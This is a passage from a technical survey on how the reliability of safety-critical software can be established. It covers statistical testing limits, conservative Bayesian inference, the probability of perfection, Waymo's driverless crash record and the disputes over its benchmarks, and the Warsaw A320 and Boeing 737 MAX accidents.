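Butler and Finelli thought the lower rows of the table too optimistic, because slow systems usually do more computing per input and somebody has to decide whether each answer is right. But a thousand computers working in parallel would cut the 1,900 years to about two, so cheap computing makes this kind of testing practical for emergency systems, though it remains far from practical for flight control.

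Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the American research organisation RAND, asked in *Driving to Safety* how many miles an automated car would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that people drive. To show with 95 percent confidence that an automated car is at least as safe as a human driver, the formula requires a test fleet to drive 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need almost 14 years. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would be expected to have three fatal accidents over that distance. If the developers changed the software, they would have to start the test again.

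### How much a clean record promises

An engineer who has just watched a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure may want to know how long it will go on. Littlewood and Strigini answered this with *Bayesian* statistics, in which a person starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called a *prior*, and revises it in the light of the evidence. For an observer who starts with no preference among failure rates, they found that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

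t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, a 9 percent chance of surviving another 10,000, and a 0.1 percent chance of surviving another million. By this rule, it would need a billion failure-free hours to have a 50 percent chance of surviving a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that an observer with no prior knowledge is unrealistic, so they also worked out what an observer would have to believe before testing. In one of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the team tests for only a thousand. An observer who gives the system a 50 percent chance of surviving a million hours after the test must have given it a 46 percent chance beforehand, so the test added only four percentage points.

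A development method's good record is weaker evidence of a new product's reliability than its users may expect. If a company has used a method on ten projects, all ten products have met their targets, and nobody had any prior view of the method, the probability that the eleventh will meet its target is 11/12. That leaves about an 8 percent chance that it will miss the target, even if the new product is as similar to the old ones as they were to each other. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence could let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but still far short of that required for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

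### Conservative Bayesian inference

The prior is the weak point in any Bayesian calculation. After studying a program's design and code, an expert on reactor protection may be willing to say "I am 99 percent sure that this program fails on fewer than 1 demand in 2,000". A full prior also requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone could honestly give. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only the first statement. The analyst considers all the priors consistent with it and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

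Bishop and colleagues worked through this case. Before any tests, the worst prior assigns 99 percent to a failure probability of exactly 1 in 2,000 and the remaining 1 percent to a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

or about 1 in 95. The expert's small doubt accounts for nearly all of it.

Suppose that the system handles 50 realistic demands without a failure. A system that always fails would have failed the first one, so the analyst can no longer assign the doubt to that case. The worst remaining case is a failure probability of about 1 in 50, which is high enough to add substantially to the risk but low enough that the system could have passed all 50 tests. With that prior, the chance of failure on the next demand is 0.000573, or about 1 in 1,750. The tests have reduced this chance by a factor of 18. Without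 the prior, they would support only a claim, at 99 percent confidence, that the system fails on no more than about 1 in 11 demands.

This is a gain from evidence that is easy to obtain, but the result depends mostly on the expert's opinion. However many tests the system passes, the method never gives a figure better than 1 in 2,000, because the worst prior puts all of the expert's confidence at exactly that value. If the expert was too sure of the original claim, the mathematics will not reveal the error until the system fails.

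Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for a different claim, the probability that the system will survive a given number of future demands. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, and then sees it handle 1,000 demands without a failure. By their method, the system has at least an 88 percent chance of surviving 1,000 more. The observer with no prior knowledge would put that chance at 50 percent.

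They emphasise that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. In this example, the worst prior for future survival puts the assessor's doubt at a failure probability of about 1 in 1,200. For a claim about the chance of failure on the next demand, the worst prior would put it at about 1 in 900. An assessor who reuses a "pessimistic" prior for another claim may therefore get an answer that is too favourable. They also cite earlier work, which found that even small departures from independence between trials can change the results significantly.

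### The probability of perfection

Failure rates are an awkward way to describe a program that may have no faults, because a program without faults would never fail, however long people used it. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, and considers it possible for sufficiently simple software. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can assign a probability that it is.

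Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, showed why this helps. If q is the probability that the program is perfect, and s is the chance that a faulty version would survive its whole service life, then the chance of a life without failures is

q + (1 − q) × s

This is at least q, however long the service life. A claim about the failure rate has no such floor:

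| System | Uses in its service life | Chance of no failure at 10⁻³ per use | At 10⁻⁷ | At 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection, 30 years | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| One type of airliner, 30 years | 3.6 million | almost 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| One model of car, 10 years | 3 billion | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% |

Testing can demonstrate a failure rate low enough for the reactor. For the car, even a rate of 10⁻⁹ per trip makes a failure somewhere in the fleet almost certain. A 90 percent chance of no failures across the fleet would require a rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per trip, which no test could establish. A 90 percent probability that the system is perfect would give the same assurance.

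Testing can substantially raise the probability that a program is perfect only if the suspected faults would cause failures often enough to appear in the test. Suppose that an assessor gives a program a 50 percent chance of being perfect, and believes that if it is faulty, it fails on 1 demand in 1,000. A faulty program would have a 1 percent chance of handling 4,600 demands without failure, so passing that test raises the probability of perfection to 99 percent. If the suspected fault causes a failure on only 1 demand in a million, the same test raises the probability from 50 percent to 50.1 percent.

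Most of the support therefore has to come from elsewhere. Bertolino and Strigini find a claim of perfection plausible for a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold, or when a formal proof rules out a particular kind of dangerous failure. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes experiments to test a theory of how software standards work. According to the theory, following the standards gives confidence that a program has no faults, and that confidence supports a conservative prediction of failure-free operation.

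Perfection here means meeting the real requirements, which even a flawless proof does not guarantee. To estimate the probability of perfection from a proof, an assessor would need to know how often programs with similar proofs turned out to be unsafe, and few people have collected such figures. The bug studies of CompCert and the three distributed systems are useful, but they cover only four products.

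Even a team that is 99 percent sure its software is perfect should run realistic tests, because the 1 percent chance that it is faulty doesn't indicate how bad the faults would be. Bertolino and Strigini give two examples from software built for very high reliability. The first Space Shuttle software had a fault that would disrupt more than one start-up in a hundred. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

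### Cheap simulation and the doubts it leaves

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can credibly claim for software, though other writers often cite their 1993 paper for one, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The reliability engineers can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence they want, and it changes as technology improves. A protection system with a few lines of code and a national air traffic control network should not have the same limit.

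By 2011, computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate very long tests. If a simulated demand takes a minute, one machine can run the 46,000 demands needed for a claim of 10⁻⁴ in 32 days. Littlewood and Strigini warned that other doubts then become more important, especially whether the test harness (the equipment and software that feed the system its inputs) and the oracle are trustworthy. An oracle that detects only half of all failures doubles the number of tests needed. If it cannot detect one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the harness reports success whatever the program does, running it ten times as long does not reduce that doubt.

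For automated vehicles, developers also use simulation to make rare events more common. In *importance sampling*, they deliberately draw dangerous situations too often and correct for this afterwards. Suppose that another car cuts in extremely close on one trip in a million. The simulator includes such a cut-in on one trip in a hundred, which is 10,000 times too often, so each resulting crash counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash. In 100,000 simulated trips there are about 1,000 cut-ins, and if the car crashes in 50 of them, the estimated rate is

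50 × (1/10,000) / 100,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per trip

The developers would need to simulate 20 million trips in ordinary traffic to expect a single crash of this kind. But the estimated crash rate depends on the assumption of one cut-in per million trips. If cut-ins really happen once in 100,000 trips, the real crash rate is ten times the estimate, and nothing in the simulation will show the error. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that rare-event methods typically need validated simulation models or other detailed inputs that an assessor may not have.

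Salako and Muhammad study a learned component in a car and the logs it produces. They consider a monitor that checks the driving software and, at each step, either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In their invented example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record only four failures, or 1 in 12,500 decisions. But if just 100 of the 50,000 situations were dangerous, the monitor missed 2 percent of the dangers, which can't be seen from the coarse log. They show that an assessor using such logs can make dangerously optimistic claims even when trying to be cautious.

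Here too, it is hard to tell whether the monitor's decisions were correct. When it brakes and no collision follows, it may have prevented one or braked for no reason. Testers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how the simulator models other drivers. The decisions are also far from independent. At ten a second, the monitor makes 50,000 of them in less than an hour and a half, and each situation closely resembles the one before, so they are weaker evidence than 50,000 separate encounters would be.

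Retraining violates the condition that the system stays unchanged. Salako and Muhammad mention recent methods for carrying evidence over from an old version to a new one, but to use them the assessor must justify assuming that the change improved the system. Retraining a large neural network can alter its response to almost any picture, so that assumption needs strong evidence of its own.

### Events that nobody has listed

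To draw test cases as in real use, engineers need to know what real use contains. The input to Ladkin's shutdown device is one line that is either high for long enough or not. For a car, engineers have to decide which roads, weather, vehicles and behaviour to include and how often each occurs. Anything they leave out has a probability of zero in the test, whatever its probability on the road. Importance sampling cannot correct this, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Nobody would have thought to include the shadow that made Leveson's car swerve. Ladkin likewise says of statistics in general that a test does not usually give any confidence about how a program will respond to an input it has never received.

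Testing on real roads doesn't require a list of odd events, since they turn up whether or not anyone has thought of them. But they turn up slowly, and developers see only those that occur where and when they test. Suppose the car cannot handle 1,000 kinds of odd event, each of which happens once in a billion miles. Together they cause one failure per million miles. In 10 million miles of testing, the developers will meet about ten of them. If they fix the car so that it handles all of these, they lower its failure rate by about 1 percent.

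## Failure records of systems in service

A large fleet in daily use encounters rare events much faster than any test on real roads can. Its record is evidence about the requirements and the domain assumptions as well as the program.

### Airliners

Airliner software has one of the longest service records of any critical software. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure of verification, and they describe the industry's methods as quite elementary. Engineers mostly review code, run tools that search it for errors, and test it. They use very little formal proof. The work is slow and expensive, but companies know how to do it. Bloomfield and Rushby blame failures in requirements and hazard analysis rather than verification. Their example is MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Its developers had not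 addressed how likely that sensor was to fail or what would happen if it did.

Another account supports a weaker version of this claim. In *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) summarise an earlier analysis of more than 370 reports on accidents and incidents in aviation, road transport and rail. The reports gave human error and specification errors as root causes more often than software implementation errors. However, they seldom had much information about subtle causes that investigators lacked the means or duty to examine, and a coding fault that leaves no trace could be among those causes. Accident counts also leave out failures that crews dealt with, such as when a software fault blanks a cockpit display but the pilots land safely.

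Even so, the record can support a stronger claim than any test before service could. Suppose that 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, and that coding faults cause no accident in those 300 million hours. Engineers could then conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate of such accidents is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, but only after the aircraft had carried passengers for 20 years. That limit is a tenth of what the regulators' derivation allows for all of an aircraft's systems together.

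### How software became reliable without proof

Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proof, asked in the title of a 1996 paper how software had become so reliable without it. He answered that programmers, like other engineers, had reviewed designs, tested heavily, added defensive checks, and kept removing errors from products already in wide use. He thought proof had contributed little directly, but that the theory behind it had improved ordinary practice.

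In 2014, John McDermid and Andrew Rae similarly asked how systems had become safe "despite inadequate and inadequately applied techniques", in the wording Gleirscher and Nyokabi quote. Gleirscher and Nyokabi decline to presume that modern systems are acceptably safe. Their survey of 124 safety practitioners suggests that decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and memory of earlier projects. If so, lessons from service reach new designs through people as much as through formal analysis.

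Trained pilots who corrected for failures, backup systems, and slow changes to proven designs also kept airliners safe. Nobody has run an experiment to show how much each of these contributed, so the airliner's record isn't evidence that a product without a pilot, or with new software every few weeks, is safe. The harm from Hoare's last method also depends on the product. When users of an office program discover its errors, they lose an afternoon's work.

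### What 271 million driverless miles support

Driverless taxis are also building up a service record, and the company Waymo publishes the most about it. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo takes its own crash data from reports that it must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. It counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it starts with crashes reported to the police in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Police never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries. It makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

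| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The numbers of crashes are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat Waymo's crashes as random events and the human figure as exact, but the difference is still too large to be due to chance. Waymo's researchers used the same method in an earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87 to 99 percent.

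Deaths are much rarer, so comparing them takes many more miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. It counted 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving in the areas where Waymo operates, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in the study's roughly 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance, and drivers no safer than average would have a one in three chance of having none.

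At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately, but they are included in its three serious crashes, so the number could be anything from none to three:

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Chance of so few if Waymo were no safer than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Waymo could claim a statistically significant reduction in deaths with zero or one fatal crash, but not with two or three. It makes no such claim and says it has not driven far enough. If its cars had half the human rate of fatal crashes, they would need to drive about 900 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it.

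### Disputes over the comparison

The human figures are partly the product of a model, and different researchers get very different ones. Both of these sets count vehicles in injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Human rate, Waymo | Human rate, Teoh and colleagues | Reduction, Waymo | Reduction, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 81% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 76% |
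| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 77% |

For San Francisco, Waymo's estimate of the human injury rate is more than five times that of Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives extra weight to the busy districts its taxis serve, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. The two estimates also cover different periods. Even in a deliberately harsh comparison, Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 per million miles, which includes minor and alleged injuries, is 55 percent lower than the 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found for humans in all the cities together. The finding that Waymo's cars have a lower injury rate than human drivers therefore holds with either benchmark, but the figure of 82 percent depends on which one is used.

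Teoh and colleagues used a different method, partly to avoid guessing how many crashes people fail to report. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police for only 22 percent of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers, with an interval from 60 to 75 percent. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the reduction was 81 percent, with an interval from 68 to 89 percent.

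The weak point is the researchers' judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report. They set aside 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. Across all companies, 16 percent of the crashes they set aside had police involvement on file. If the same share of Waymo's 308 should have been counted, Waymo's total would rise by about 49 and the reduction would shrink from 68 to 44 percent, a large change that would not reverse the finding.

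The companies supply the descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering every company that files with the regulator, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort the descriptions by type of crash. In 26 crashes, damage recorded elsewhere in the file indicated that the automated car had run into the other vehicle, but the model, working from the descriptions, classified only 7 of these that way. In 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the description did not mention the injury.

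Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers. Nobody inside a driverless taxi can be hurt when it travels between passengers, and 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the Insurance Institute's study involved an empty car. Jang found that someone was injured in 28 percent of driverless crashes and 66 percent of crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44 percent for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The reduction in airbag crashes is 82 percent, the same as for injuries. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction in injuries, though they probably explain some of it.

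Some critics accept the numbers but object to average human driving as the standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Teoh and colleagues also say that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a system safe. Waymo answers that the comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody publishes the mileage of sober, attentive drivers. Insurance claims allow a stricter comparison with newer cars, which have more safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports one such study over 25.3 million miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human drivers and 90 percent lower than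 for drivers of the latest cars.

Choosing a stricter benchmark does not help if there are too few data. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reports that they found Waymo's rate of serious crashes to be 1.5 times as high. Waymo objected to their definition of "serious" and to applying results from one city to another. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because the city's data on such crashes disagreed. Even with perfect city data, the finding would have rested on three Waymo crashes, so few that chance alone would let the true ratio be anything from about 0.3 to 4.4.

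Waymo is the only company whose crash rate outsiders can calculate, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers enough data. Cruise, which ended its driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, but nobody outside the company can say whether that was many or few for the distance driven. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common measure for comparing companies' claims. Waymo's good record therefore doesn't show how safe driverless cars are in general.

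Service has also shown how often other drivers run into Waymos from behind, which would have been hard to predict. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are down 96 percent, but its rear-end injury crashes are down only 48 percent and now make up almost half of its injury crashes. The Waymo is usually the vehicle in front. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Cautious driving may provoke some of these crashes, but human-driven cars also get hit from behind when they stop at red lights, and the counts alone cannot separate the two explanations.

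### When past use supports a claim about future use

Thomas distrusted arguments that infer a new product's safety from trouble-free use elsewhere, which engineers call "proven in use" arguments. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives some guidance on the statistics. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) considers a typical request, in which a client wants to run critical software on an operating system that has logged 100 million hours without a failure of the function in question. The client needs to show fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and 30 million failure-free hours would be enough to show this with 95 percent confidence.

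Ladkin and Littlewood think the argument will almost never work. The calculation treats the record as a series of independent runs, and for an operating system the only plausible run lasts from start-up to shutdown. The input to that run is everything the system receives during it, including the order and timing. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice, so even a long record contains only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The results apply to future operation only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical, not just similar.

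Their example is software with a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. In that mode the program shows its internal data to a technician and stops doing its critical job. The supplier's records leave out maintenance sessions, since nobody thinks of them as normal use. If the new installation occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail there, although the inputs otherwise match the old ones.

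For some claims, the old and new conditions need not be identical. If one demand in a million is of a kind missing from the record, then at worst all of those demands fail, which adds one failure per million demands. That would invalidate a claim of 10⁻⁷ failures per demand but hardly affect a claim of 10⁻³. The lower the claimed failure rate, therefore, the more closely the conditions need to match. Showing that they match is difficult because a system can depend on its surroundings in hidden ways. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a product did not use satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

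Driverless cars have the same problem with each new software release. Waymo combines all its releases in one total, arguing that smaller groups would have too few crashes for statistics, and evaluates each new release by other means before using it. How much the road record can add depends on the kind of crash. Waymo (2026) reported that the fleet had covered a little over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so it drove about 50 million in the following three months. At the average rate so far, 0.6 serious crashes and 34 injury crashes would be expected over that distance. If a bad release doubled both rates, the fleet would have about 68 injury crashes, a clear increase, but only about one serious crash, which would be indistinguishable from chance. A fault that affects only serious crashes could stay hidden in the total for a year or more.

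The surroundings change too. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in five areas with little snow, so it offers no direct evidence about freeways or Boston winters. When the New York report came out, the company's spokesman warned against extrapolating its safety from one place to another, a warning that applies equally to the company's own expansion.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require that somebody detect every failure. Crash reports fall far short of this, because nobody files one when a car runs a red light without hitting anyone. The gap has little effect on comparisons of crash rates, since the figures for human drivers also leave out near misses. It matters more to engineers who want to find a fault before it hurts anyone.

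### Growing the fleet in stages

Developers can limit the harm from what they don't yet know by starting small and expanding as the record improves. Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's annual driverless mileage grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024 in Phoenix, and from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco. The company added cities one at a time and kept human drivers in some cars to supervise the automation.

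By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. Cars exactly as dangerous would have about three serious crashes in 14 million miles, and cars ten times as dangerous would have about three in 1.4 million. If the operator stops to investigate after the third serious crash, there will be about three in either case. Deploying in stages works because the harm before discovery depends mostly on how many crashes it takes to prompt an investigation, and much less on how dangerous the system is.

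That holds only while the fleet is small enough for the operator to react in time. Waymo's cars now drive about 4 million miles a week. If the whole fleet received a software release ten times as dangerous as human drivers, it would have about eight serious crashes in the first week. The operator of a large fleet therefore needs to stage software releases as well as expansion to new cities, sending each release to a few cars first.

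However carefully a company does this, the public takes part in the test, including pedestrians and cyclists who, unlike the passengers, did not choose to be involved. To justify not waiting until the cars are safer, Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the introduction of automated cars under several assumptions. In the model, introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

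The argument is strong if the first cars really are slightly safer, but the road record can't show that early in a programme. Average human drivers would be expected to have only 0.2 serious crashes in a million miles, so a clean record over the first million is almost no evidence that the cars are safer. The decision to begin has to rest on other evidence, such as simulation, closed-track tests and supervised driving. The RAND comparison also adds up harm over the whole population, so it does not settle whether it is fair to put one neighbourhood at risk to benefit people elsewhere and in the future. It also omits the effect that one terrible crash can have on a programme. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise car dragged one in 2023, and Teoh and colleagues say that these crashes were enough to shut both programmes down.

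The public has a better reason to accept the risk if it also sees the results. A company that keeps its mileage secret exposes people to the same danger, but outsiders can't learn whether its cars are safe. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want the regulator to require every operator to report mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles counted separately.

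## Accident investigations

Crash statistics show how often a fleet crashes, but rarely why. Investigators work backwards from a single crash to find its causes. Each crash is a severe, unplanned test of a theory about how a system and its surroundings behave, and the theory's prediction was wrong.

Accident investigators use the entailment K, S ⊢ R in reverse. If the domain assumptions (K) and the specification (S) together guarantee the requirement (R), and the requirement was not met, then either the machine departed from its specification or some assumption about the world was false. Investigators can often tell which from flight recorders and software logs. If the machine met its specification, they have to find the false assumption, which may be one that nobody wrote down.

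### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw while a storm front was crossing the airport. The fullest account is *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994). The wind the tower had given the crew amounted to a headwind of about 10 knots on that runway. Pilots arriving earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, so the crew flew faster than normal as a precaution. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind.

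By then the front had changed the wind's direction, and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above its limit of 10. Its right main landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from the threshold. The left gear did not register contact until nine seconds and 755 metres later.

The A320 had three means of stopping, and each had its own conditions:

| Device | Effect | Condition |
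|---|---|---|
| Spoilers | Panels on the wings rise and destroy lift | At least 6.3 tonnes on each main leg, or the wheels on both legs turning at more than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Engine thrust points forwards | At least 6.3 tonnes on each main leg |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | Friction slows the wheels | The wheels on both legs turning faster than 80 percent of a computed reference speed |

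During those nine seconds the pilots could not use the spoilers, reversers or brakes. The spoilers and reversers then began to work, and the brakes took hold about four seconds later. Only 1,275 metres of wet runway remained when the left landing gear touched down. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots (133 km/h) and hit an earth embankment 90 metres beyond it. The training captain in the right-hand seat died in the impact, and a passenger died from the fumes of the fire that followed.

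The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the crew had continued a landing that was too fast and too far along the runway when they could still have climbed away and tried again. It added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the braking systems, and that the manual had too little information about how much runway a faster landing needs. It asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

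### Whether the braking logic was at fault

Harper used the Warsaw accident to illustrate the environmental limit, the accident rate that remains however reliable a system's parts are. He saw no flaw in the design, because braking on unevenly loaded wheels can throw an aircraft off the side of the runway, and the system delayed braking until the weight was even. He thought the main cause was that air traffic control had misinformed the pilots about the wind. He said he was writing partly from memory and invited corrections.

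His account needs some correction. According to the commission's description of the system, the wheel brakes could work without weight on the landing gear. The commission's narrative of the flight is less clear, and in it the brakes could work only once the wheel speed reached 72 knots. The tower's wind data were out of date because the weather service had supplied them late. But the crew also had a wind display in the cockpit, and their ground speed was well above their airspeed, which happens only in a tailwind.

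The calculations in Leyman's *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) are the most useful evidence on the logic. Leyman had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, so he had a reason to defend it. He estimated that when the nosewheel came down, at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's 58.8 tonnes. The remaining 9.3 tonnes were enough to compress one main leg, but compressing both required 12.6 tonnes. Even with the wings level, the pilots would have waited about four seconds.

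Wheel speed could also unlock the spoilers, but the lightly loaded, worn tyres slid over the water on the runway and did not spin up. The designers had allowed for two different signs that the aircraft was on the ground, but high speed and standing water prevented both. The logic was also circular, because spoilers put weight on the wheels by destroying lift, and at Warsaw they could not deploy until enough lift had gone.

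The false domain assumption was therefore that, soon after any touchdown, either both legs carry 6.3 tonnes or the wheels turn at 72 knots. Leyman worked out how far from the threshold the aircraft would have stopped if one thing had been different. The runway was 2,800 metres long:

| Change | Stopping point |
|---|---|
| None, and no embankment | 3,160 m |
| Spoilers and reversers unlock once one main leg and the nosewheel are down | 2,745 m |
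| Tyres grip the wet runway normally, which also ends the delay | about 2,350 m |
| Airspeed and tailwind at the highest values in Lufthansa's manual | 2,225 m |

The larger Airbus A330 and A340 actually used the logic in the first change. Leyman writes in his discussion that this logic would have stopped the aircraft at 2,510 metres, but in his table the aircraft stops there only if the aquaplaning is also removed. With the logic alone, the aircraft would have had 55 metres to spare, which is a thin margin given that he had to estimate some of the aerodynamic data.

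Harper is right that no component failed and that the system did what its designers intended. He could also have given a better reason for the lock than the risk of veering. Thrust reversers must not deploy in flight. In 1991, one did on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. Any condition strict enough to prevent this may sometimes also stop a pilot from using the reversers on the ground.

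But he goes too far in finding no flaw. By Leyman's estimate, the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa let its pilots add up to 20 knots when they expected windshear, and the wind that evening was gusting by 5 knots either way. A crew could have followed the airline's rules and still experienced the delay. Airbus's manual allowed only 15 extra knots, which left a more reasonable margin of 8. The logic and Lufthansa's manual were each defensible alone, but together they left a margin of only 3 knots for gusts. The environment did push the aircraft past a limit, but the designers and the airline had set that limit.

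Specialists argued about what to call this. In *Wondering about Mishaps with Computer-Based Flight Control*, Ladkin (1996) recounts that Peter Mellor of City University regarded undesirable behaviour as a design fault in itself. Leyman answered that a design can tolerate some abuse but never all of it. Ladkin had suggested calling it a requirements failure, which fits the three-knot margin best.

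More formal rigour would have helped a little. Proving that the program met its specification would have revealed nothing, because the program did meet it. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the pilots' manual in a formal notation of states and the actions that change them. He found ambiguous conditions, several names for the same thing, and places where it was unclear whether a lever had to be in a position or move into it. His method also uses separate variables for a fact about the world and the computer's version of it, such as "touched down" and "sensed touchdown", and seeing both listed may prompt an engineer to ask when they differ.

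The answer has to come from aerodynamics. Engineers would have needed to calculate the load on each leg at the highest permitted speed plus a gust, or measure it in test landings on a wet runway. The calculation is short, and the aircraft's designers had better data for it than Leyman did.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and its pilots

A mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both cases, the flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft, was giving a false reading.

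Boeing had added MCAS so that the aircraft would handle acceptably when its nose was very high. When the sensor reading passed a threshold, MCAS turned the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released them. An earlier version had also required a high g-force to activate, but Boeing dropped that condition when it extended MCAS to lower speeds.

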